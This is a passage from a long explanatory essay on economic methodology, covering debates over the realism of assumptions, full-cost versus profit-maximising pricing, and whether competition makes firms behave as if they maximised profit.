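| Heuristic | Ignore the deficit for now and correct for it later | Corrected prediction: £99 billion | Corrected prediction: £70 billion |

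If the assumption is about negligibility, the economist is making a factual claim, which, as Mäki stresses, ought to be true. A theory may falsely assume that there is no deficit, provided the deficit really makes no appreciable difference. If the assumption sets the theory's domain, then the more unrealistic it is, the less the theory covers. A theory that holds only for balanced budgets is of little use in a country that hasn't balanced its budget for twenty years. A heuristic assumption does no harm only if somebody eventually corrects it.

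Musgrave also conjectured that economists shift from one meaning to another when critics press them. Our economist predicts investment of £100 billion, and it turns out to be £70 billion. The economist replies that the theory was only ever meant for balanced budgets. When a critic points out that governments hardly ever balance them, the economist says that the assumption was just a first step. Each answer would have been respectable if it had come first. But a bold claim about every economy has become a narrow claim about a few, and then a promise to improve the theory later. Nobody may have noticed the change, because the wording of the assumption stayed the same.

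Friedman could accept much of this. He had said that the formula for falling bodies works where air resistance makes no appreciable difference, which amounts to a negligibility assumption, and he thought that only predictions could show where this is the case. The assumption that managers calculate is harder for him to defend under Musgrave's scheme. An economist who assumes that the joiner works out marginal revenue isn't leaving anything out. The closest reasonable claim is that the joiner's real method leads to nearly the same price as the calculation would. That may be true, but the economist can hardly defend it without finding out what the method is.

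Economists sometimes make an assumption only because they can't get an answer without it. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls these tractability assumptions and shows what can go wrong with them. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed measuring productivity growth as the growth of output minus the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its importance in production. The right weights are shares of cost measured at marginal cost, which nobody can observe. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, in which price equals marginal cost and shares of revenue can serve as the weights.

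Suppose a factory charges 20 per cent more than its marginal cost and wages take 60 per cent of its revenue. In a boom its workers put in 10 per cent more hours, while its capital stays the same. If doubling both labour and capital would double output, the correct weight for labour is 1.2 × 60 per cent, or 72 per cent, so output rises by 7.2 per cent without any improvement in productivity. Solow's formula subtracts only 6 per cent and counts the remaining 1.2 per cent as productivity growth. In a slump the same error makes productivity seem to fall. Productivity measured in this way rose in booms and fell in slumps, and in the 1980s Robert Hall argued that this was at least partly an effect of assuming perfect competition. Hall dropped that assumption but had to assume that productivity grew at a constant average rate, and Werner Roeger later found a way to do without either assumption.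 Hindriks thinks economists regard replacing assumptions in this way as progress, which would be odd if they did not care whether their assumptions were true.

### Looking under the bonnet

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the most direct reply to Friedman. He granted, for the sake of argument, that economists want a theory only to predict its target phenomena correctly, and tried to show that they should examine its assumptions anyway. He thought economists had found Friedman persuasive because of an argument that is only implicit in the essay, and he compared it with a similar argument about used cars.

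| Theories | Used cars |
|---|---|
| A good theory correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain. | A good used car is safe, economical and comfortable to drive. |
| So the only test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts those phenomena. | So the only test of a used car is whether it is safe, economical and comfortable to drive. |
| So it is irrelevant whether the theory's assumptions are realistic. | So nothing that a mechanic finds under the bonnet is relevant. |

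Nobody would buy a car on this reasoning. The first statement in the right-hand column is roughly true, and the third follows from the second, so the mistake must lie in the step from the first to the second. A buyer wants a car that will run well for years, but a test drive lasts perhaps half an hour and covers a few local roads. If buyers could observe everything the car would ever do, they would have no reason to open the bonnet. Since they can't, a mechanic who finds a cracked hose tells them something about how the car will run on future journeys.

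Economists are in the same position. They have seen how a theory performed in some places and years, and they want to use it in others. If they knew its predictions would be right, they would not need the theory. Hausman thought inspecting a theory's assumptions was especially useful when economists apply it in new circumstances or try to repair it after it has failed. The economist Robert Lucas had already made a famous argument of this kind in 1976 about policies that change the behaviour a model relies on.

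Long gives an example of a theory that needed inspecting. In early 2001, someone proposes that a constant force in the universe produces one Tolkien film a year. The theory is absurd, but its author says that only its predictions matter, and it predicts correctly in 2001, 2002 and 2003. It fails in 2004 because the studio had made three films and released them all. Anyone who had asked how films get made would have expected this.

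Hausman thought that some false assumptions do no harm. A broken air conditioner is no reason to reject a car in Alaska, and economists who study the grain market can likewise assume that grain is infinitely divisible, although it comes in grains. Inspection is also not always worth the trouble. If a friend's old car has run for seven years without a fault, a buyer can learn a lot from its record, and the same is true of a theory with a long record of success. But statistical tests are usually harder to interpret than test drives, which gives economists an additional reason to inspect a theory's assumptions.

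Friedman's best answer is that the mechanic's knowledge of which parts matter also rests on successful predictions, since mechanics learned that cracked hoses are dangerous by seeing what happened to cars that had them. Hausman agrees, and says that economists should judge whether an assumption is good enough by the success of predictions in general, including those about matters the theory was not designed to explain. The remaining dispute is whether a survey of managers or an experiment on consumers counts as evidence about a theory of prices. Hausman holds that it does, because the theory implies something about how managers and consumers behave.

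Friedman conceded that assumptions can provide indirect evidence, but he may have come to this late. Picchio reports in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* that the historian J. Daniel Hammond found an earlier draft without the part of the essay that contains most of the concessions. Hammond attributes the change to criticism from Friedman's colleagues Arthur Burns and George Stigler. The concessions make the essay more sensible, but with them it no longer gives economists a reason to ignore what they find when they examine a theory's assumptions.

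### A city on a checkerboard

Some of the best-known models in economics make no definite predictions, so they earn no credit under Friedman's test. The economist Thomas Schelling published one in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). It needs only a board of 64 squares and some pennies and dimes, which stand for two groups of people. The reader scatters the coins over the board, leaving some squares empty, and chooses a rule for when a coin is content, such as that at least a third of its neighbours, counting diagonals, are of its own kind. The reader then moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, until no coin needs to move.

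A penny with three pennies and five dimes around it is content, because three eighths is more than a third. If one of those pennies moves away, the first penny has two of its own kind among seven neighbours, which is less than a third, so it moves too. Its departure may push another penny's share below a third, and its arrival elsewhere may do the same to a dime. The board usually ends up with large blocks of pennies and large blocks of dimes, although every coin would have been content as part of a minority. Like Hayek's footpath, the segregation results from individual choices, though nobody chose it.

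Schelling wanted to help explain the separation of black and white residents in American cities, but his model places them on a checkerboard. Robert Sugden, whose essay on such models Hausman also reprints, asks how we can learn anything about real places from this one. Treating the board as a restriction on the theory's domain would leave the theory with no content beyond the mathematical result that people segregate if they live on a grid, come in exactly two colours and follow Schelling's rule. The board also isn't a real city with some of its features removed. Sugden asks what anyone would have to remove from Norwich to turn it into a checkerboard, and there is no good answer.

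Sugden himself proposes that Schelling's model describes an imaginary city that could have been real, and that we reason from it to real cities much as we reason from one real city to another. Someone who has found segregated housing in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Buffalo will expect to find it in Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work in all five cities even though their streets differ. Schelling's city can be added to these cases if it is credible. For Sugden this means that its assumptions fit together and agree with what we know about how people behave, much as the characters in a realistic novel do things that such people might do. It also helps if the result survives changes to the model. Sugden ran Schelling's model on a computer with various rules and kept finding segregation, and he expected the same from a board of triangles or hexagons.

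Sugden is right that such models persuade people in this way, but it is risky to be persuaded like this, since a novel can be credible and still describe things that never happened. He writes that because real and imaginary cities show the same effect, it is at least credible that they share the same cause. But landlords who turn away black tenants, banks that refuse them mortgages and differences in income could also produce segregated cities, and a good modeller could build a credible imaginary city around any of these causes.

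Sugden also overstates how little prejudice the model needs when he says that segregation emerges whatever proportion of unlike neighbours people will accept, unless they are entirely indifferent. Suppose a coin moves only when it has no neighbour of its own kind. On a well-mixed board, only a few coins will need to move, and the board will still be well mixed when they have finished. Schelling concluded more cautiously that a mechanism like this *could* work. That is enough to refute anyone who infers from a sharply divided city that its residents must want to live in one. To find out how much of the division in Detroit comes from mild preferences, researchers would have to investigate the preferences, the landlords and the banks.

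### When the records fit more than one theory

When several theories fit the evidence, Friedman wanted economists to choose one by its simplicity and fruitfulness. In a footnote, he described the choice as a matter for "some such arbitrary principle as Occam's razor", the rule that one should prefer the simpler explanation. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) points out that Friedman never explained why economists should choose one theory at all, or considered that they might report what every plausible theory predicts. Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, or that choosing them leads to better decisions.

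The choice matters most when a government is about to do something new. Suppose half of the unemployed people in a town take a training course. Within a year, 80 per cent of them have jobs, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not take it. The government is considering making the course compulsory, and two economists have different theories.

The first economist thinks the two groups are alike, and so the course caused the difference. The second thinks the people who signed up were the most employable, and the course only kept them from looking for work. On this theory, 90 per cent of those who signed up would have found jobs without the course, while only 40 per cent of the others would have found jobs if made to take it. Both theories fit the town's records perfectly.

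| | Employed if everyone takes the course | Employed if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| First theory: the groups are alike | 80% | 60% |
| Second theory: the most employable signed up | 60% | 75% |
| Range across all theories that fit the records | 40% to 90% | 30% to 80% |

An economist who chose the first theory because it is simpler would make the course compulsory. If the second theory is true, making the course compulsory would leave fewer people in work than abolishing it. More records of the same kind would not help the economist choose between the theories, because nobody can observe how a person who took the course would have done without it. Econometricians call this an identification problem.

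The last row of the table shows what we can conclude from the records without any theory about who signed up. Half of the people took the course and 80 per cent of those found work, which is 40 per cent of the whole group. If everyone took the course, anywhere from none to all of the other half might find work, so the total must lie between 40 and 90 per cent. If nobody took it, the same reasoning gives a range of 30 to 80 per cent.

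The government can still make a reasonable decision without pretending to know which theory is true. One method Manski recommends is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. If everyone takes the course, the worst case is that 40 per cent find work when 80 per cent could have, a loss of 40 percentage points. If nobody takes it, the worst case is 30 per cent instead of 90, a loss of 60 points. So if the government has to treat everyone alike, it should choose the course. If it can divide people between the two options, it does better to give the course to 60 per cent of them, which reduces the largest possible loss to 24 points. If it chose those people by lottery, the results would also help to show which theory was right.

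Manski and two colleagues have applied the same method to climate policy. Several dozen groups of scientists run their own climate models, and past records do not show which is best. The three economists treated each credible model as possibly correct, rather than averaging the models into one forecast, and looked for the policy that would do least badly in the worst case.

Ranges this wide will disappoint anyone who wanted a forecast, and the usual way to narrow them is to assume more. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions lead to stronger conclusions that people have less reason to believe. In the training example, if we also assume that the course never makes anyone less likely to find work, then at least 70 per cent would be employed if everyone took it, and at most 70 per cent if nobody did. The government could then make the course compulsory without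 any risk of reducing employment.

But the town's records can't show whether that assumption is true. To judge it, somebody would have to find out what the course teaches, how many hours it takes and whether the people on it stop applying for jobs.

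## How firms set prices, and what they say about it

Before Friedman wrote his essay, several economists had asked the people who ran firms how they set prices. The answers started the dispute over profit maximisation that Friedman wanted to settle.

### What the managers said

In the 1930s demand collapsed, but many prices in industries with only a few sellers barely moved. Two Oxford economists, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, questioned 38 British firms about their pricing and published the results in 1939. A high proportion used what Hall and Hitch called full-cost pricing. In their description, quoted by Mongin (1986) in *La controverse sur l'entreprise (1940-1950) et la formation de l'« irréalisme méthodologique »*, the firm starts with the direct cost of a unit, adds a percentage to cover overheads, and adds a conventional percentage for profit, often 10 per cent. Overheads per unit depend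 on how many units the firm makes, so it also has to assume some normal level of output.

Hall and Hitch thought firms priced this way because they could not know their demand or marginal revenue. The rule, they thought, could produce the greatest profit only by accident. But their explanation of why prices stayed the same assumed that firms knew a good deal about demand. They argued that a firm that raises its price will lose many customers because its rivals won't raise theirs, while a firm that cuts its price will gain few because its rivals will cut theirs too. It therefore does best to leave its price alone. As Mongin (1997) points out in *The Marginalist Controversy*, this conclusion follows only if the firm is trying to maximise its profit.

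The rule was also less rigid than it sounded. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, notes that a few of the 38 firms admitted they might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and more said they might charge less in a deep slump. General Motors calculated an elaborate standard price from its costs and the return it wanted, but generally quoted a lower price.

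Richard Lester, an American labour economist, began the fiercest part of the quarrel in 1946. He had noticed that some industries in the South added jobs faster than their northern rivals even after a minimum wage raised their relative costs. He sent companies a questionnaire about how they responded when their labour became relatively more expensive. Their most frequent responses, in order, were:

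1. to make production more efficient
2. to bring in labour-saving devices
3. to try harder to sell
4. to change the price or quality of the product
5. to reduce output and employment.

The textbook model of a competitive firm predicts the response that came last. Lester was also struck that improving efficiency came first, because a firm that can become more efficient when wages rise was presumably missing a chance to make more profit before they rose.

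### Machlup's driver

Fritz Machlup answered Lester and the Oxford economists together. He objected that questionnaires reach unrepresentative samples, can steer the answers without anyone noticing, and use words that managers and economists understand differently. He also argued that the findings damaged only the simplest model, in which a firm in perfect competition maximises its profit over a short period. Other models of a profit-maximising firm could accommodate them. For example, rivals with similar costs will set similar prices if they all add the same percentage, so full-cost pricing could help sustain a cartel.

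His best-known reply compared the manager with a driver overtaking a lorry. A theory of overtaking would include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration the driver can expect. A real driver sizes up the situation and goes, without calculating any of this.

Machlup (1967) returned to the comparison in *Theories of the Firm* because he thought readers had missed half of it. If fog comes down on a busy road, the theory predicts slower traffic and more accidents, but not whether any particular driver will slow down. He thought the theory of prices was limited in the same way. It predicts how a rise in wages will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what that price will be or what a particular corporation will charge. Even then, it predicts only the direction of the change and gives no good clue to its size. For this purpose, he wrote, the firm is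 a "theoretical link" between a cause and a change in prices, and resembles a real company only by coincidence.

The first of this defence's two weaknesses is that much of the evidence concerned the effects of changes, which Machlup agreed the theory ought to predict. Lester had asked what firms did when their relative labour costs rose, and Hall and Hitch had asked what happened to prices when demand fell. Mongin therefore thinks the defence had little force, except against Hall and Hitch's remarks about rules of thumb.

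The comparison's other weakness is that it depends on there being many sellers. Machlup accepted that where sellers are few, economists need to know more about a firm than that it maximises its profit. Heflebower found that only 13 of Hall and Hitch's 38 firms were in industries with many sellers.

Machlup's position also changed. In 1946 he defined a firm's costs and revenues as those that business people "perceived or fancied", which sounds like a reason to ask them. In 1967 he apologised for that passage, saying it gave the impression that the people in the theory were real and could be interviewed. Mongin compares Machlup's layers of defence to the joke about a man accused of returning a borrowed kettle with a hole in it, who says that it was whole when he gave it back, that it already had the hole when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Machlup's side likewise held that some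 of the survey findings were both false and irrelevant.

### Asking octogenarians

*Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (2009) credits the essay with a major part in ending the controversy. It uses the letters that Friedman and the economist Don Patinkin exchanged between 1948 and 1950 to show how Friedman responded to the critics.

Friedman wrote that testing economic theories by questioning business people was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. A manager might say that he prices at average cost, with minor deviations when the market requires them. Friedman thought this was no more helpful than a billiard player saying that he just figures out each shot and then rubs a rabbit's foot. He accepted, however, that surveys could suggest why a theory's predictions had gone wrong.

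Friedman compares asking managers about their firms to asking eighty-year-olds why they have lived so long, a question they are poorly placed to answer. The comparison is fair when a manager explains why the firm has prospered. It is less fair when a manager describes how the firm works out a price, because managers can observe that, just as an eighty-year-old can reliably report whether she smokes.

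Friedman had a better point when he asked what evidence could contradict the rival theory, full-cost pricing. The economist R. A. Gordon, for example, had written of an "irresistible tendency" to price on the basis of average total cost, but later allowed that firms go below full cost to meet competition and above it when goods are scarce. If the margin over cost can be anything, the theory doesn't predict what price a firm will set. But profit maximisation has the same problem if economists may choose whatever demand curve makes the observed price the most profitable one.

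### When a fixed margin gives the greatest profit

A firm can add the same percentage to its costs every time and still charge exactly the price that maximises its profit. Whether it does so depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. To sell one more unit, a firm has to lower its price slightly, and so loses a total of *P*/*e* on the units it was already selling. Marginal revenue is therefore *P* − *P*/*e*. Profit is greatest where this equals marginal cost, *MC*, which gives

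*P* = *MC* × *e*/(*e* − 1)

as long as *e* is greater than 1. If *e* never changes, neither does the best percentage margin.

Suppose a workshop makes lamps that cost £20 each in materials and labour. It sells 100 a week at £30, and *e* is 3. The formula gives a price of £20 × 3/2, or £30, so an owner who always adds 50 per cent to cost charges the profit-maximising price without needing to know about elasticity. The table compares this owner with a maximiser when circumstances change. Profits are weekly and leave out rent, which is the same whatever the price.

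| What happens | Cost of a lamp | *e* | Most profitable price | Price with a 50% margin | Greatest profit | Profit with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £20 | 3 | £30 | £30 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Metal becomes dearer | £24 | 3 | £36 | £36 | £694 | £694 |
| Customers find other lamps they like as much | £20 | 5 | £25 | £30 | £1,244 | £1,000 |
| A rival closes | £20 | 2 | £40 | £30 | £1,125 | £1,000 |

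When only the cost changes, nobody watching the prices could tell the owner from a maximiser. To tell them apart, an economist needs a case where elasticity changes. Higher demand doesn't necessarily change elasticity. If twice as many people want lamps at every price, *e* is still 3 and the best price is still £30.

Overheads provide another test. Suppose the rent is £500 a week, or £5 a lamp at the normal output of 100, and the owner adds 20 per cent to the full cost of £25. The price is again £30. If the rent rises to £700, this owner will charge £32.40, but a maximiser will stay at £30 because the rent does not affect which price earns the most profit. If instead the metal for each lamp costs £4 more, the maximiser's price rises by 20 per cent to £36, while the full-cost price rises by 16 per cent to £34.80.

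### A test that nobody ran

Economists already knew the formula. Joan Robinson's analysis of monopoly included it as (*P* − *MC*)/*P* = 1/*e*, and Mongin says that it influenced Heflebower, whose 1953 conference report persuaded most American economists that the matter was settled. Heflebower had gathered good evidence that margins changed over time, roughly in line with booms and slumps, and that actual prices departed from full cost in a similar way. He concluded that firms took demand into account, so he kept the accepted theory and rejected its rival.

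But the formula gives the size of the margin for a given elasticity, and Heflebower did not try to check whether actual margins were that size. Under the formula, margins would rise in a boom only if demand became less elastic. Mongin calls the affair a "fascinating example of inconsistent application of empirical methods".

The critics missed a similar opportunity. The economist Wilford Eiteman showed managers several curves and asked which looked most like their own costs. The overwhelming majority chose curves on which unit cost falls until the plant is at or near full capacity. If unit cost falls all the way to capacity and a firm can sell as much as it likes at the market price, the firm maximises profit by producing at full capacity. A profitable firm of this kind that regularly ran at 80 per cent of capacity would have refuted the maximisation hypothesis. But Mongin shows that neither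 Eiteman nor Lester properly checked which of their firms were in competitive markets or how much they were producing.

Machlup himself judged in 1967 that the dispute had ended in a draw. Textbooks still taught marginal analysis, while journals kept publishing alternatives to it.

### Asking again

Later surveys were much larger, and their results resembled Hall and Hitch's. Martin summarises a 1983 survey of the thousand largest American industrial companies, in which 417 of 501 companies based their prices on full cost. Altomonte (2015) reports on more than 14,000 European firms. Of those that set their own prices, about 75 per cent added a margin to total cost, and 25 per cent added one to variable or marginal cost.

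These numbers rule out Machlup's worry that the original answers came from a few odd firms. They don't show that the firms fail to maximise profit, since a manager who adds a margin to full cost may adjust it whenever the market changes. Altomonte therefore also looked at what American industries had done. Prices followed variable input costs significantly less closely where fixed costs were likely to matter more, as full-cost pricing predicts and as in the example of the lamps and the more expensive metal. This evidence is only suggestive, because industries with high fixed costs may also have fewer sellers or longer contracts.

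The economist Alan Blinder tried to ask firms better questions. In *On Sticky Prices* (1994), he granted that a pool player cannot explain mechanics, but thought the player should recognise the right explanation on hearing it in plain English. He and a team of graduate students interviewed 200 randomly selected American firms about why they changed their prices so seldom, describing a dozen economic theories to them without jargon.

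The managers were selective about which theories they accepted. A textbook table published by Macmillan gives the share of firms that accepted each one. Only 10 per cent said they avoided price cuts for fear that customers would suspect lower quality. About 20 per cent accepted that their marginal cost was flat and their margin constant. Nearly 30 per cent accepted that their demand becomes less elastic when it shrinks, presumably because the customers who care most about price leave first. By the margin formula, such a firm should raise its margin in a slump, the opposite of the pattern Heflebower found.

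Blinder and three colleagues published the full results in *Asking About Prices* (1998). Firms producing only about a tenth of the output covered said that their marginal cost rose as they made more, and about 40 per cent said that it fell. These answers are hard to reconcile with the textbook model of perfect competition, in which rising marginal cost stops a firm from expanding, but they are compatible with a firm like the joiner's, where falling marginal revenue sets the limit.

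Blinder's method addresses part of Friedman's objection, because managers can choose among explanations more easily than they can invent one. But they may still choose the explanation that makes them look sensible, and researchers can only check whether managers act on it by looking at their prices.

### One price from coast to coast

Retail chains come close to providing the test that Heflebower never ran, because a single chain sells the same goods at similar cost to people who respond very differently to prices. For *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used scanner records from 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and mass merchandisers, with more than 22,000 stores between them. They estimated elasticities from how sales responded to price changes, then compared actual prices with those that would have maximised profit.

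Suppose a jar of sauce costs a chain $2. The formula gives a price of $2.67 in a poor neighbourhood where *e* is 4, and $3.33 in a rich one where *e* is 2.5. Most chains instead charged nearly the same price everywhere, despite large differences in their customers' incomes and in local competition. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this near-uniform pricing cost the median chain $16 million a year in profit. Poorer households may also pay considerably more, relative to richer ones, than they would if the chains followed the formula.

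This result does not depend on managers' testimony. It concerns prices, which the maximisation hypothesis is supposed to predict, so Friedman could not dismiss it as a complaint about assumptions. The estimated loss is less certain than the finding that prices are uniform. Shoppers who stock up during a sale make demand look more elastic over a few weeks than it is over a year, and the calculation may leave out drawbacks of charging different prices, such as annoying customers.

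An economist can always say that such costs explain the whole $16 million and that the chains are maximising after all. Machlup saw the danger in this kind of reply when he considered letting managers care about things other than money. A theory is hard to test if economists can add whatever motive they need. The reply would be credible only if someone measured the costs separately.

The hypothesis did better at explaining differences in average prices *between* chains, which were broadly consistent with the formula. Chains whose customers were less sensitive to price tended to charge more. An economist could use the maximising model to compare an expensive chain with a cheap one, but should not use it to predict what will happen to prices in one town when its main employer closes. Friedman held that a theory includes the conditions under which it works, and here the data show one of them.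 Yet the idea of a maximising firm gives no reason to expect a chain to choose its general level of prices well and then forgo millions of dollars by charging the same in every town.

When DellaVigna and Gentzkow looked for reasons why chains charge uniform prices across their stores, people in the industry often mentioned managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. Friedman allowed this use of testimony, and the two reasons lead to different predictions. If inertia keeps prices uniform, a chain that installs better pricing software should start to vary them from town to town. If managers are protecting the brand, they will probably buy the software and keep charging one price.

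## Whether competition makes firms act as if they maximised profit

The typical chain in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's study gives up an estimated $16 million a year by charging the same prices everywhere, yet it stays in business. This poses a problem for an argument Friedman used to defend the maximisation hypothesis without asking how managers think. He wrote that a firm's decisions may come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If they happen to match those of a well-informed maximiser, the firm prospers and can expand. If not, it loses resources and survives only while outsiders put in more money. Over time, most output should come from firms that behave like maximisers, even if none of their owners tried to maximise profit.

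The argument from competition gives a reason to expect the theory to keep working in new cases, which a careful user of the theory would want. It also describes a real process, so economists can investigate whether competition is strong enough to make firms act as if they maximised profit.

### Better than the competition

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made a similar argument but claimed less for it. He thought "maximise your profit" was useless advice when any choice could turn out in several ways. One investment may offer a higher average return than another but also a greater risk of heavy loss, so it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. To survive, a firm needs a positive profit, not the greatest possible one, and it can earn that by doing better than its actual rivals, even if none of them is doing as well as it could.

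In the previous section, the lamp maker whose rival closed used the usual 50 per cent markup and earned £1,000 a week before rent, when £1,125 was possible. If the rent is £500, the owner still makes £500 a week, which is £125 below the maximum, and is in no danger of closing.

Alchian also allowed for luck, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops as soon as the players are level again. If they toss once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have survived by chance, and nobody can rule this out without knowing how many firms started.

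He nevertheless thought economists could predict a good deal. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells a researcher that he has kept the same number of workers. Firms that happen to use less labour for each machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. This is a better answer to Lester's questionnaires than Machlup's, because it accepts what the managers say. But it predicts only the direction of the change, and it doesn't require any firm to be in its most profitable position.

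Firms also copy one another. Alchian thought conventional mark-ups were imitations of past success that had become rules. Trial and error can improve a rule without finding the best one. He compared it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without finding the top of the mound. He warned that an economist who expects firms to end up where they would have with perfect foresight may be "pushing his luck too far", since competition can select only from what somebody has tried.

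### What the stronger argument needs

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's stronger conclusion in a Yale dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that he found from his models that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that Winter's critique is less well known than the essay it answered.

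One assumption is that firms stick to their habits. Winter distinguished a firm's rules from the actions they lead to, and Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces the idea to Edith Penrose's 1952 criticism of Alchian. A baker who sets the price of bread by rolling a die each morning may make an excellent profit on Monday, but that doesn't make a good price on Tuesday any more likely. Competition can't spread good decisions unless something in the firm makes it likely to repeat them.

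For competition to have this effect, firms also have to reinvest what they earn, and even then the process can be slow. Suppose two bakeries each start with half a growing market. The better one earns 10 per cent a year on its capital and the worse one 8 per cent. Both reinvest everything, so their sales grow at those rates. After *t* years the worse bakery's sales are (1.08/1.10)ᵗ times those of the better one. After twenty years it still has 41 per cent of the market. Its share falls to a quarter when it sells a third as much as the better one, which takes ln 3 ÷ ln(1.10/1.08), or about 60 years.

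| Growth of the better bakery | Growth of the worse bakery | Years until the worse one has 25% of the market | Years until it has 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 12 | 23 |
| 10% | 5% | 24 | 47 |
| 10% | 8% | 60 | 120 |
| 5% | 4% | 115 | 230 |

The last row shows the original pair when their owners spend half the profits instead of reinvesting them. Competition works faster in a market that isn't growing, because the bakeries' expansion pushes down the price of bread until the worse one makes a loss.

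The table also holds only if nobody opens a new bakery. If newcomers instead take 1 per cent of the original market each year, and half of this goes to bakeries run in the worse way, bakeries of that kind never disappear. Their share settles at about 20 per cent, the level at which newcomers replace the share lost to competition.

Finally, conditions have to stay the same for long enough. Richard Nelson and Winter, whose book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) developed these ideas, pointed out that a rule may be more profitable than other rules in some market conditions and less profitable in others. If one bakery does better when flour is expensive and the other when it is cheap, and the price swings every twenty years, each may regain in one period what it lost in the last.

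Even if all these conditions hold, the survivors need not be maximisers. In Winter's model, firms stop growing or shrinking when their profits reach zero, so a firm with some other rule can survive beside the maximisers if its rule leads to the same action at the prices that then prevail. Similarly, the lamp maker who always adds 50 per cent to cost charges the same price as a maximiser while the elasticity of demand is 3. Competition at that elasticity could go on for a century without removing the rule. When the elasticity changes, the lamp maker and a maximiser will charge different prices, and this is just when an economist would want to use the theory to predict what happens.

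Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, quote the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who argued in 1957 that if survival is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should build their theories on survival, since it leads to profit maximisation only under some conditions. Following this advice would mean modelling how firms grow and fail, and finding out when they come to resemble maximisers.

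Blume and Easley modelled a market in which owners can expand only by reinvesting their own earnings. They found that a firm will drive out another if it consistently earns a higher return and the two firms' owners are equally patient. This supports Friedman. But as firms grow, their output changes prices, which changes which firms are most profitable. Prices can therefore fluctuate forever without reaching the levels textbooks predict, even though every surviving firm is maximising its profit.

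The result is worse for Friedman when firms can raise money from investors. If all investors judge firms correctly, badly run firms never get started, so competition has none to remove. If some investors are wrong, they may keep financing bad firms, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples these investors get richer. Friedman had mentioned outside money as an exception, but most large companies normally use it.

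Markets with few sellers pose a further problem, because a firm can give up some profit to reduce its rival's profit by more. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this spite. Suppose two quarries each sell 30 loads of stone a week at £40 a load, and each load costs £10 to produce. Each extra load sold lowers the price by £1. Each quarry earns £900 a week, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one of them sells 40 loads instead, the price falls to £30, and that quarry earns £800 while its rival earns £600. The quarry that gave up £100 has more to reinvest than its rival, so it may well be the one that survives.

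### Traders who are wrong and stay rich

Friedman's argument should fit financial markets better, since traders can move their money in seconds and lose money immediately on a bad bet. In a later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley studied under what conditions traders with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth.

Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and repeatedly bet against each other on a fair coin. Ann knows it is fair, while Bob thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. Each divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to how likely they think each is. Bob's wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, whenever the coin lands heads and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, whenever it lands tails. One head and one tail together therefore multiply it by 0.96. After 50 heads and 50 tails, he has about 13p for every £1 of hers.

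Now suppose that Ann spends 5 per cent of her wealth after every toss and Bob spends only 2 per cent. One head and one tail then multiply his wealth relative to hers by 0.96 × (0.98/0.95)², which is about 1.02. In the long run Bob will own nearly everything, because he saves enough to make up for being wrong.

Blume and Easley proved that if traders are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs will eventually hold all the wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk. The proof requires that traders can bet on every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within limits. If traders cannot bet on some events, those with mistaken beliefs can survive and even prosper.

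Bradford De Long and colleagues showed in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990) how mistaken traders might earn more than well-informed ones. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. One has a fixed price, while the price of the other depends partly on the moods of traders who misjudge it. A well-informed trader can see when this second asset is underpriced, but will soon have to sell it, and by then the mistaken traders may have become even gloomier. The risk created by these changing moods leads well-informed traders to buy less of the asset, so it has to offer a higher return. Mistaken traders who are usually too optimistic hold more of the asset and collect more of that return.

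This doesn't show that mistaken traders survive, because people in the model live for only two periods and have no time to build up or lose a fortune. In a second paper in 1991, De Long and colleagues let wealth accumulate and found that some mistaken traders could come to dominate the market, but they assumed that these traders did not affect prices. The two papers make it unsafe to assume that anyone still trading must be right, but they don't establish how much of the money in real markets mistaken traders hold.

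### How far apart rival firms are

If competition quickly removed firms that performed badly, rivals in the same industry should get similar output from the same resources. The economist Chad Syverson checked this in a 2004 study of American manufacturing plants, using census records from 1977. He ranked the plants in each narrowly defined industry by productivity, meaning the output they got from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th.

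Some of this gap comes from measurement. Census records don't show how skilled the workers are, and a plant that charges high prices can look productive if researchers measure its output in dollars. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) therefore studied products such as concrete and bread, whose physical quantities they could compare, and still found large differences in productivity. They also found that demand for a plant's products affected its survival more than physical productivity did, so an inefficient plant can outlast a more efficient one if demand for its products is stronger.

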